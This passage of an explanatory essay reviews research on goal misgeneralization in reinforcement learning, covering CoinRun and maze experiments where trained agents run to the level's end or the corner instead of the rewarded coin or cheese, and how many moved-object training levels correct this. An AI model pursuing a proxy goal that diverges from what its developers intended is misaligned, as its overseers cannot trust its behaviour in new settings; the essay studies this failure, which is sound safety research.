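# Training diversity and learned goals in reinforcement learning: the rewarded object, its correlates and reward itself

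## CoinRun, the cheese mazes and a goal with a correlate

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour that brought reward becomes more likely. An agent trained this way can play a game very well but, when someone changes the game a little, use the same skill to pursue the wrong thing. The best-known examples come from two small games in which the agent has to reach a coin or a piece of cheese. The object was in the same place throughout training, and when the experimenters later moved it, the trained agents mostly went to the old place. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. It can happen even when the reward is exactly right, as it was in these experiments, which rewarded agents for reaching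 the object and not for going to a particular place.

### Levels, policies and returns

Both games generate their levels from random seeds, each level with its own layout. An episode is one attempt at a level. The policy (or actor) is the part of the trained network that chooses actions. It takes in the current picture of the game and outputs a probability for each available move. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number just under 1. In the CoinRun experiments described below, γ is 0.999. A coin worth 10 therefore adds more to the return the sooner the agent reaches it, about 9.5 after 50 steps and about 6.1 after 500.

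A second part of the network, the critic, estimates the return still to come from the current position, and only the training algorithm uses this estimate. The usual algorithm here is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which works in rounds. In each round, the agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm compares the result of each action with what the critic predicted. Actions that beat the prediction become more probable and those that fall short become less probable, within a limit on how far the policy may shift in one round. The procedure never specifies what the reward was for.

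### A coin on the right, a cheese in the corner

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). In this side-view platform game, the character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and the episode ends when the agent takes it, dies or uses up 1,000 time steps.

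Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, then made CoinRun the first of 16 games in a suite called Procgen, where reaching the coin gives a reward of 10. The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character, so the far end of a long level is out of sight at the start. The generator changes the number and type of platform sections, the crates and the obstacles between levels, but the coin stays at the right-hand end.

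An agent can earn much of the reward from that regularity alone. To set the bottom of their scoring scale, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with the picture blanked out, and for CoinRun they put the score such a policy can reach at 5 out of a possible 10. This means a blind agent can collect the coin in about half of the levels, presumably by running and jumping to the right.

In the second game, Maze, the player is a mouse that moves in four directions to find the only piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and the whole maze is visible. Procgen's version places the cheese at random, so experimenters had to alter the game to give the cheese a fixed position, as the coin already has in CoinRun.

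### What the agents did when the object moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiment that became the standard example. They used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun for 200 million time steps across 100,000 levels, with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin to random accessible points. The agent still jumped and dodged obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin and finished at the right-hand end. They also trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner, an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. When they then placed the cheese at random, the mouse still went to the corner. Both results held across several random seeds. An earlier version of the paper, from 2021, used the term "objective robustness failure".

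It is less certain whether the CoinRun agent ignores the coin entirely. An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often their agent would have touched an invisible coin. It reached the visible coin more often than that, which suggests that the coin had some influence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind with another training algorithm, a network with memory and ten random seeds. They found almost no influence, since their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The two teams agree on the agent's main behaviour and differ only on whether the coin also had some effect.

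The maze agents look more mixed. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested one of the Langosco networks in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese diverges from the route to the corner. The network reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. It had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, so the cheese's position had already varied a little, and the result is not a clean test of the fixed case. Still, the maze agents only tend to go to the corner, and in some networks that tendency is fairly weak.

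### Skill kept and skill lost

Goal misgeneralization, informally, is when an agent in new levels still acts competently but pursues something other than what earned reward in training. An agent that has lost capability instead falls into a chasm or gets stuck. Because both kinds of agent may score badly, Langosco and colleagues counted the two failures separately in CoinRun. They classed dying or getting stuck as a capability failure, and reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralization.

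An example from Shah and colleagues shows why the difference matters. Their agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world, and it can learn the order by following a partner that knows it. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, so it probably scored about zero, as an agent that does nothing usually does. When they swapped the partner for one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it, incurred repeated penalties and scored far lower than a policy that moves at random.

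Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally, by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The first assumes that the agent is pursuing a goal and averages over the possible goals. The second assumes that it follows a fixed rule for turning observations into actions and averages over the possible rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent gets low reward in the new environment while following paths that are more probable under the first explanation. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the goal's former location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second (lower means more probable). For a policy that had memorized one route and wandered when it started elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, so the fixed rule explained it better.

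The test classifies the cases correctly, but the researchers constructed these paths specifically for it, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, the diagnosis is based on where the agent ends up.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would enable it to achieve that goal. They also state that their definition does not require the network to contain any internal representation of a goal. Likewise, "pursue" here refers only to what the agent reliably does.

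### A hundred thousand layouts and one position

Varied layouts help an agent learn skills that work on new levels, though even 100,000 levels may not teach it the intended goal. In the original CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones, while agents trained on 16,000 levels solved about 98% of both. A network can solve a hundred levels by memorizing sequences of moves, but to solve thousands it has to learn to jump and dodge.

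But varying the layout only rules out policies that fail when the layout changes. A policy of going to the right-hand end never fails in these levels, because the coin is always there.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (such as reaching the corner) is also optimal for the true goal (reaching the cheese). A policy's regret is the best return possible in a level minus the return the policy obtains there, so a policy that is optimal for reaching the corner has zero regret in a non-distinguishing level. They write that such levels "never offer a training signal against optimally pursuing the proxy goal".

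The arithmetic is short. Take two policies in CoinRun, one that goes to the coin and one that goes to the end, and suppose they are equally skilled. With the coin at the end they follow the same route, touch the coin at the same step t and collect the same discounted reward, 10γᵗ. The difference between their returns is zero in that level and in every other level of the kind, so it is zero on average however many levels the generator makes. What could separate the two policies is a distinguishing level, one in which pursuing the end earns less than pursuing the coin, and the fixed-coin training contained none. (Adding some changes the outcome a good deal, as the next section reports.)

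Reward does not favor either policy, so which one the agent learns must depend on something else. This is usually called inductive bias, the tendency of a network and training algorithm to learn some solutions before others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues think "move right" was easier to learn than "move to the coin". Networks of this general type can learn to look for coins, but ordinary CoinRun did not require it. Cobbe and colleagues also built a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, that scatters several coins at random over a level, and there an agent with memory and a much longer training run came reasonably close to optimal play.

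### The object, its correlate and the reward

So far we have considered two possible goals, the coin and the end of the level. It is easy to overlook a third, reward itself, when discussing these experiments.

The rewarded object is the item that triggers reward when the agent collects it, here the coin or the cheese. A correlate, which many papers call a proxy, is a feature that accompanies reward in training but does not cause it. CoinRun has several: the right-hand end of the level, the wall there, and the direction "right". The reward itself is the number that the training algorithm receives, 10 for a coin. In ordinary CoinRun, all of these occur together, and an agent pursuing any one of them would behave the same way. Only changing the game can separate them, and different changes separate different pairs.

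| What the agent pursues | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin moved, still pays reward | Coin moved, and another object pays instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Takes the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| The right-hand end | Takes the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Reward itself | Takes the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the other object, if it can find out what pays |

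The test levels in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment belong to the middle case. They can show that an agent pursues the end of the level and not the coin, but they can't be used to distinguish an agent that pursues coins from one that pursues reward, because the reward moves with the coin.

To pursue reward, an agent would also need some way to detect it or work out where it comes from. The Langosco networks receive only the picture and have no memory, and taking the coin ends the episode, so the policy never has to act on a picture that follows a reward. The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues did receive its past reward as an input. It still kept following its partner, which had correlated with reward in training, even though its inputs now included the resulting penalties.

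I would be wrong to read much about reward-seeking in general into that one agent, however. -- 

The agent's training partners always knew the right order, so training never penalized trusting a partner. The agent's network was also trained to predict the partner's position, which may have favoured following the partner over following the reward signal.

The distinction raises two questions. The first is whether agents learn whatever feature best predicts reward. The fixed-position coin and cheese experiments cannot test this, because the object and its correlate predict reward equally well in training. A test needs training levels in which the correlate sometimes fails. The second question is whether an agent that has learned to go to the coin wherever it lies is a reward-seeker, meaning a system that represents what brings reward and acts on that representation, or only an agent that goes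 to coins.

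## How much agents improve when the coin or cheese is moved in training

Three research teams have run four experiments in which they sometimes moved the coin or cheese from its usual place during training. In some experiments, they left the object in its usual place in most levels, put it somewhere random in the rest, and varied the share of random levels. In others, they moved it in nearly every level but kept it near its usual place, and varied the size of the area where it could appear. Placing the coin randomly in a few levels gives the agent rare but strong evidence against "go to the end", while shifting it slightly in most levels gives frequent but weak evidence.

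In CoinRun, agents improved a great deal with little movement of either kind. Agents in mazes needed much more.

### Random coins in 2% of CoinRun levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin was randomly placed during training. They tested the agents in levels where the coin was always randomly placed, and counted how often each agent missed the coin and reached the right-hand end. They describe generalization as "greatly improved" when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Larger shares improved it further.

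The original paper plots the failure rates but doesn't state them in the text. In a comment on a forum post about the same experiment, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), adamShimi read the plot as showing that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels cut failures to about a third of their original frequency. This is a large improvement, but many failures remain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that training with 2% random placement "prevents" goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, which is a stronger claim than the original paper makes.

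Although 2% is a small share, it means that about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels had a random coin. Training lasted 200 million time steps and an episode lasts at most 1,000, so each agent played at least 200,000 episodes, and about 4,000 of those would have had a random coin. The actual number of random-coin episodes is probably several times higher, because a skilled agent finishes a level in far fewer than 1,000 steps.

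As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, Langosco and colleagues did not try any share between zero and 2%, so the experiment doesn't show where the improvement begins. Half a percent might have worked as well, or done nothing.

These agents had also already seen levels like those in the test, because training included randomly placed coins. For an agent trained with 2% random coins, such levels were rare but not new. Langosco and colleagues list this experiment as the one exception to their rule that agents never see the test environment during training. The result therefore concerns how well an agent learns from rare examples, and doesn't show how it would handle a kind of level that training left out.

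The same commenter also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of randomly placed coins rose. The commenter guessed that some of these coins push the agent towards something more complicated than running right before it is skilled enough to do it.

A simpler possibility is that agents that go for coins take more risks, since a coin on a high ledge or next to an enemy is harder to reach than the end of the level. This would raise the number of deaths even if the agents were just as good at dodging. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because descriptions of the measurement differ. In the forum post, jbkjr and Langosco describe running all the agents in levels with randomly placed coins. In the later paper, Langosco and colleagues state that they counted capability failures in the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization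 in the test levels. If so, the two rates come from different levels, and adding them does not give a total failure rate.

### How often an agent hits the coin by accident

The baseline for any CoinRun result is the chance coin rate, which is how often an agent that ignores the coin touches it anyway.

Langosco and colleagues estimated it with their invisible coin, but here too they give the figures only in the plot.

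Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated Langosco's *CoinRun* training, with the coin always at the end of the level, and tested the resulting standard agent on 50,000 other levels with the coin placed at random. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that picked at random between moving right, jumping to the right, and moving down and to the right collected it in 55.50%, only 3.63 percentage points lower.

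With 50,000 levels, the sampling error on the agent's rate is about 0.2 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. But the agent may not have been going for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may just be better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. An agent that survives longer passes more of the places where a coin could be. Armstrong and colleagues also show a level in which the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is in plain view behind it.

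An invisible coin is a better baseline in this respect because it is tested with the same trained agent, which survives equally well with and without a visible coin. The almost identical rewards Shah's team measured this way fit the view that better survival explains most of the 3.63 points.

Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in Langosco's plot. They report that a member of the Langosco team confirmed using a different baseline but considered the Armstrong team's scoring reasonable. Because the baselines differ, we can't use the 55.50% to recover the failure rates missing from the earlier paper.

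Armstrong's team, which made these measurements, works partly at Aligned AI, a company whose proprietary method, ACE, is presented in the paper and looks better if the standard agent does badly. The ACE agent first trained with the coin at the end of the level, then collected pictures from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward. The algorithm proposed two reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin, and a person could pick the right one by comparing two pictures. After 100,000 more steps of training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of the test levels.

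The ACE agent, which was trained to pursue coins, sometimes turned back for one it had passed but still missed more than a quarter of them. It scored about 72% on this test, while an agent that ignores coins scores about 55%. The standard agent's 59% is therefore close to the bottom of a narrow range.

A randomly placed coin does little to train an agent out of running right if the agent runs into it anyway. If a right-running agent touches about 55% of random coins, it misses about 45%, so in the 2% experiment it would have missed a moved coin in only about 0.9% of training levels. The share of levels that corrected the agent was probably lower still, because some of those misses would be deaths, and an agent pursuing the coin might have died there too. This figure is rough because it applies Armstrong's baseline to another team's agents, but it makes the improvement in CoinRun more impressive.

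### Coins in the last fifth of the level

Shah and colleagues moved the coin a short way in many levels instead of a long way in a few. They altered CoinRun to place the coin at a set percentage of the level's length and then drop it until it landed on something solid. They trained agents on different ranges of positions, all ending at the right-hand end of the level, and drew positions at random from each range in steps of 10%.

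Agents that trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. Shah and colleagues conclude that even mild variety in the coin's position is enough for agents to learn the intended goal. In sample videos the agent also still dodged obstacles and monsters skillfully, so the drawback that the forum commenter noticed is not obvious here.

This result is in one way stronger than Langosco's, because the test included coins in the first half of the level, where no coin had been during training. An agent that had learned "run to the last fifth of the level, then get the coin" would have done just as well in training but would have failed this test.

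Still, the result doesn't show that rare changes are enough. With steps of 10%, a range from 80% to 100% contains three positions, or two if one end is excluded. If all three were used, the coin was away from the end of the level in about two thirds of the training levels. That share is more than thirty times as large as in Langosco's experiment, though the coin was moved a shorter distance.

The team's measurements also leave some uncertainty. They report the average reward over 1,000 episodes, which doesn't separate coins the agent pursued from coins it hit by accident, and they show most of the results as a plot. For each of the ten random seeds, they kept the version of the network that earned the most reward in periodic checks during training. This favours good results, but it can't explain the contrast between the agents, because the fixed-coin agents had the same advantage and still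 ran past the coin.

### Cheese near the corner

The same kind of change helped much less in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the top-right corner. They varied the region's size from 1, where the cheese was always in the corner square, to 16. They then tested the agents in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy "until the region is quite large", which the team found somewhat surprising. They don't say how large the region must be for this to stop, and they again present the results in a plot.

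If the size is the number of squares along one side, a region of size 16 has 256 squares. That would cover about 41% of the area of the largest mazes in this game, which are 25 by 25. In the many mazes no more than 16 squares wide, the region would presumably cover the whole maze. Training at size 16 therefore includes many mazes where the cheese can be anywhere.

Mini and colleagues studied a maze network trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 region, which is in the lower part of the scale. The network usually went to the cheese but clearly still used the corner.

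Moving the cheese within a 5-by-5 region removed a narrow correlate, the exact corner square, but left a broader one, the top-right area. The cheese is in the corner square in only a small minority of levels, so "go to the corner square" is the wrong rule in most of them. But the cheese is always in the top-right area, so an agent that heads there first and then goes to the cheese loses little or nothing in training. An agent that keeps this habit has not failed to learn from rare examples, because no training level contradicts the habit.

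The same could be true of CoinRun with coins in the last fifth of the level, where "run to the last fifth, then get the coin" would also have earned full reward. But the CoinRun agents went for coins everywhere, while the maze agents did not go for cheese everywhere. Something other than how well each policy predicts reward must explain the difference, and the next section discusses some possible reasons.

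### From one level in 100,000 to one in ten

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the most systematic of the four experiments. They built three small grid-world games, based on ones Langosco's team had used, in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. Each square has a 25% chance of containing a wall. The network receives separate grids of zeros and ones that mark the walls, the mouse and each kind of object, so it doesn't have to recognize them in a picture.

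In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the changed levels, it can be anywhere in the maze.

Cheese on a Dish also has a dish, which usually shares a square with the cheese. Only the cheese brings reward. In the changed levels, the cheese and the dish are in separate random places. Touching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first gets no reward.

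In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The usual levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to pick up every key. The changed levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. A mouse that still collects every key wastes time on keys it can't use, so it opens the chests later.

The team trained agents on mixtures of usual and changed levels:

training mix = (1 − α) × usual levels + α × changed levels

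Here α is the share of training levels that are changed, and nearly all changed levels are distinguishing levels. The values of α ranged from 0.00001 (one level in 100,000) to 0.1 (one in ten). For comparison, some agents trained on no changed levels and others on only changed levels. The standard training method, domain randomization, drew levels from the same fixed mixture throughout. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The test used 256 changed levels.

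Under domain randomization, agents in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share of changed levels reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. (The team also tried training methods that look for levels in which the agent does badly. These mostly got by with smaller shares, and the next section explains how.)

The agents below these thresholds were still skilled but pursued the wrong goal. The team found that they did well in the usual levels and, in the changed levels, scored highly on the proxy goal, such as reaching the corner.

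An episode of Cheese in the Corner lasts at most 128 steps, so 200 million steps contain at least 1.5 million episodes. When 1% of levels had the cheese at a random place, the agent failed even though it would have met more than 15,000 such levels, about 93% of them solvable.

### What moves the threshold

The 1% and 10% thresholds seem to depend on how long the agents train. The team reran Cheese on a Dish with longer training, up to 1.5 billion steps. With 0.1% of levels changed, agents failed at 200 million steps but gradually stopped failing as training continued. At lower shares, extra training brought smaller and smaller gains. This test used only three random seeds.

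The way objects are represented in the network's input also affected the results. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the network receives six identical grids marking the dish and only one marking the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the extra grids to make the dish easier to learn. When the dish had only one grid, agents trained by domain randomization were fairly robust even with very small shares of changed levels. Adding dish grids made them much more likely to fail, although the rewards stayed the same. The 1% figure therefore depends on how prominent the dish is in the input.

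Another follow-up combined the two kinds of change. In Cheese in the Corner, it limited the cheese in the changed levels to a square region around the corner and varied the size of that region. The test levels had cheese anywhere. Agents trained by domain randomization did badly at every size. This fits Langosco's finding that small movements around the corner teach the mouse little, but adds little to it. Agents failed even when the region was the whole maze, so the share of changed levels must have been too low. The experiment therefore can't show how much the region matters once the share is high enough.

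### Which cheese positions an agent can handle

The same average score can come from an agent that is fairly good in every level or from one that succeeds in some and fails in others. To help distinguish these cases in Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one maze, with the same walls and starting point for the mouse but the cheese in a different square each time. They then made maps by colouring each square according to the average return that a trained agent earned with the cheese there.

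As the share of changed levels rose, the agents reached the cheese on more of the squares. A middling average can therefore come from an agent that reliably reaches the cheese in some places and misses it in others. The maps also contain what the team call "blind spots", cheese positions where an agent fails although its training method made it robust elsewhere.

The maps cover one layout and one of eight training runs for each setting, so they can't show how common blind spots are or whether other runs would have them in the same places. But they are a reason for caution about the CoinRun results, which are all averages. An agent that collects most random coins may still miss nearly all the coins in certain positions.

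### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Smallest amount that worked | What remained wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Share of levels with a random coin | 2%, the smallest share tried above zero | By one reader's estimate, about a third of the original failures; possibly more deaths or stuck agents |
| CoinRun (Shah and colleagues) | Length of the stretch in which the coin could lie | The rightmost 20% of the level | No clear failure reported, but average reward can hide missed coins |
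| Maze (Langosco and colleagues) | Size of the corner region containing the cheese | No exact size given; the region had to be "quite large" | With smaller regions, agents still used location |
| Cheese in the Corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Share of levels with the cheese anywhere | About 10% | Agents still failed at 1%; some maps had blind spots |
| Keys and Chests (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Share of levels with many keys and few chests | About 10% | With smaller shares, agents collected too many keys |
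| Cheese on a Dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Share of levels with the cheese and dish apart | About 1% | At 0.1%, agents needed much longer training |

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels removed much of the failure, though not all of it. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese had to move in about one level in ten, and in Langosco's mazes the agents kept using location even though the cheese moved in most levels. People sometimes sum up this research by saying that changing a small fraction of levels removes the problem, which is roughly right for CoinRun but not for the mazes.

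The gap between CoinRun and the mazes may be smaller than it looks in the table, because the teams judged success by different standards. Langosco and colleagues described a partial improvement as a great one, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues set their thresholds where the failure had nearly disappeared. CoinRun might need more than 2% under the stricter standard, and the mazes might need less than 10% under the looser one.

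The training also differed. The CoinRun agents learned from colour pictures, while the grid-world agents learned from grids of zeros and ones. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, was ten times higher in Langosco's experiments than in Abdel Sadek's. A higher rate might let an agent learn more from a few changed levels, though neither team tested this. No one has yet used the same network and settings to test the same range of shares of changed levels on both CoinRun and a maze. That would be the most direct way to find out how much the results depend on the game.

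The grid worlds Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish are easier to compare because they had the same training method, number of steps and maze size, yet their thresholds differed by a factor of ten. Within Cheese on a Dish, changing only the number of grids that mark the dish made agents much better or worse. So even if 2% is enough in CoinRun, we have no good reason to expect it to be enough in another game.

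In the 2021 forum comments, adamShimi also suggested that fewer changed levels may be needed when the wrong goal is not much simpler than the right one. "Go to the top-right corner" seems more complicated than "move right", and so closer in difficulty to "go to the cheese". On this view, mazes should need fewer changed levels than CoinRun. Later results suggest the opposite, although differences in training make this a weak test.

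## Why a few changed levels can be enough, and when they are not

An agent uses the same network in every level, so what it learns from one level with a moved coin can change how it plays all the others. This is why changing 2% of levels can make a difference. The calculated amount of reward that the wrong policy loses in those levels is about the same in cases that ended differently, so something else must matter too.

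### From a changed level to a changed policy

Suppose a CoinRun agent has learned to run right, and training now includes a level with the coin on a ledge halfway along. Because the policy outputs probabilities, the agent sometimes jumps onto the ledge and touches the coin, and sometimes runs past underneath.

If the agent touches the coin on the ledge, it receives the reward of 10 immediately. The critic learned mostly from levels with the coin at the end, so its estimate at the ledge is lower than 10. If the end were 100 steps away and the path were safe, the estimate would be about 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.05. The reward exceeds this estimate by about 1, so PPO makes the jump onto the ledge more probable.

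If the agent misses the coin, it reaches the right-hand wall, where the critic's estimate is close to 10, and gets no reward. In the sample episodes that Shah and colleagues published as *coinrun videos*, the agent that goes to the end runs out of time with zero reward. The shortfall is about ten times as large as the surplus from an early coin, but PPO assigns most of it to the wrong actions. It spreads each prediction error back over the preceding actions, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of γλ per step. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999 and λ to 0.95, so an action 20 steps before the error gets about 35% of the full weight, and an action 100 steps before it gets about half a percent. Running past the ledge is therefore barely penalized, at least until the critic's estimates have adjusted. On these numbers, the agent probably learns more from the coins it touches than from those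 it misses.

The adjustment then carries over to other levels. If the network responds more strongly to a coin overhead, it does so wherever a coin appears overhead. The usual levels reward both policies equally, so training on them doesn't reverse the change, and small corrections can accumulate.

### How much the wrong policy loses

Let p be the share of levels with a randomly placed coin, and let b be the rate at which an agent takes the coin by chance. The success rate is the share of levels in which the agent takes the coin. We assume for now that a coin-seeking policy always takes it.

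success of the coin-seeking policy = 1

success of the policy that runs right = (1 − p) + pb

shortfall = p(1 − b)

With p = 0.02 and b ≈ 0.555, the shortfall is 0.02 × 0.445, or about 0.9%, as estimated earlier. If the reward is 10, that is less than a tenth of a point per episode.

Even 0.9% may be too high, because real agents don't collect every coin. The best agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested collected 71.7% of randomly placed coins. If no agent could do better, the shortfall would be 0.02 × (0.717 − 0.555), or about 0.3%.

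The same calculation works for Cheese in the Corner, where domain randomization failed with 1% of levels changed. A perfect mouse would succeed in only about 93% of the changed levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated, because the rest are unsolvable. Nobody has measured how often a mouse heading for the corner reaches the cheese by accident, but a typical route crosses about 12 of roughly 125 open squares, so the rate is probably near 10%. The shortfall is then about 0.01 × (0.93 − 0.10), or 0.8%.

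The size of the loss can't be the whole explanation for when a few changed levels are enough. The wrong policy loses about as much in the maze as in CoinRun, but changing 2% of levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents, while changing 1% did not correct the mouse's behavior in the maze. In Cheese on a Dish, which is a closer match, a mouse that goes to the dish also loses a little under 1% when 1% of levels are changed, yet changing 1% was enough there.

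### Possible reasons for the difference

The CoinRun and corner experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

| | CoinRun, 2% changed | Cheese in the Corner, 1% changed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss from the wrong policy | 0.3% to 0.9% | About 0.8% |
| What the agent sees | Colour picture centred on the character | Fixed grids showing the whole maze |
| Training levels | 100,000, which the agent replays | New levels in every round |
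| Training length | 200 million steps, up to 1,000 per episode | 200 million steps, up to 128 per episode |
| Chance contact with the object | About 55% | Perhaps 10% |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Bonus for varied actions | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The setting in the last row rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities spread out. A larger bonus makes an agent try more actions, including ones its current policy would rarely take.

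No experiment has isolated the effect of any of these differences between the two games, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

One explanation is that chance contact helps the agent learn. The wrong policy loses less reward when it often touches the object by chance, but each contact also gives the agent a rewarded example of touching it. A thousand randomly placed coins give an agent that runs right more than 500 such examples, while a thousand moved cheeses might give the mouse 100. If agents learn mainly from successes, as the PPO arithmetic suggests, they are easier to correct in CoinRun.

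The agent's view may also matter. The CoinRun picture moves with the character, so a coin three steps ahead looks much the same in the middle of a level as near the end. In the maze, the agent sees the whole layout, so cheese in another square is a different input. This would help explain why the agents that Shah and colleagues trained with coins in the last fifth of the level went for coins everywhere, while Langosco's mouse learned little from cheese near the corner. It would also fit the patchy maps from Cheese in the Corner.

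A third possibility is that the number of changed levels needed depends on what the mouse has already learned from the usual ones. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and dish lie together at a random place, so the mouse has to learn to reach any part of the maze. It then only has to learn from the changed levels which of the two objects to follow. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse learns routes to a single square in the usual levels and has to learn the routes to all the others from the changed levels.

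All of these explanations fit the results, but such explanations are easy to find once the results are known. Centring the maze view on the mouse, or showing the CoinRun agent the whole level, would test the second explanation directly.

### Why a nearly optimal policy can pursue the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general result about rare distinguishing levels. They scale rewards so that every return lies between 0 and 1. Real training rarely finds the best possible policy, so they allow it to stop at any policy π whose average return V(π) over the training levels is close enough to the best:

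V(π) ≥ max V − ε

Here ε is the optimization slack, the amount of return that training may leave uncollected. A distinguishing level is one in which some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than C of true return. As before, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training. Their share in deployment is β.

By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the slack is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and has a true return there more than βC below the best possible.

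The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy in every level and does so at the expense of the true goal in distinguishing levels. By definition, it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. It can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε.

If β is close to 1, the same policy fails in nearly every level after training. For example, suppose a policy never gets the cheese in changed levels. If these levels make up 1% of training, the policy loses at most 1% of the scale during training, but it can lose the whole scale in deployment if every level there is changed.

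The condition α ≤ ε covers the worst case, in which the proxy policy earns no reward in distinguishing levels. A policy that sometimes touches the object by accident loses less, about α(1 − b) under the earlier approximation, so it stays within the slack until α exceeds ε/(1 − b). With CoinRun's chance coin rate as b, this limit is about 2.2ε.

The theorem proves only that such a policy exists and gives no probability that training will find it. The policy that goes to the cheese is also within the slack. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they don't model inductive bias, which would have to determine which of the two policies training finds. The theorem applies equally to Cheese on a Dish with and without the extra dish grids, so it can't explain why agents did worse with the extra grids. It also can't be used to predict thresholds such as 1% or 10%, because nobody knows ε for a particular training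 run.

It also gives no guarantee when α is larger than ε. In Cheese in the Corner with 10% of levels changed, the cheese is in any given square of the 13-by-13 maze in about 0.06% of training levels. A policy that fails for ten of those squares would lose about 0.6% of its successes. This may be why agents with good average scores still have blind spots.

### What longer training adds

A smaller share of distinguishing levels should be enough after longer training if that training brings the policy closer to the best return and so reduces ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues interpret their long runs in Cheese on a Dish this way, because agents trained with 0.1% of levels changed eventually stopped failing. With smaller shares, agents trained by domain randomization for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods described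 below.

An agent trained for longer also sees more changed levels, and their number may matter more than their share of all training levels. The team ran 256 copies of the game in parallel for 128 steps per round. If each copy played one new level per round, 200 million steps would cover about 1.56 million levels.

| Share of changed levels | Steps | Changed levels met | Result in Cheese on a Dish |
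|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | About 15,600 | Robust |
| 0.1% | 200 million | About 1,600 | Failed |
| 0.1% | 1.5 billion | About 11,700 | Failure gradually disappeared |
| 0.01% | 1.5 billion | About 1,200 | Improved little |

The pattern is consistent with an agent in this game needing several thousand changed levels, however small their share of the training levels. But the long runs weren't designed to separate the effect of the number of changed levels from that of their share.

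Even if the idea is right, the number of changed levels needed must depend on the game. In Cheese in the Corner, about 15,600 were too few. Training for longer also takes a lot of compute, since an agent trained with a tenth of the share of changed levels would need ten times as many steps to encounter the same number of them.

### Minimax expected regret

The alternative is to train more often on the levels that expose the wrong policy. Regret, the shortfall from the best possible return in a level, can identify them. A mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere.

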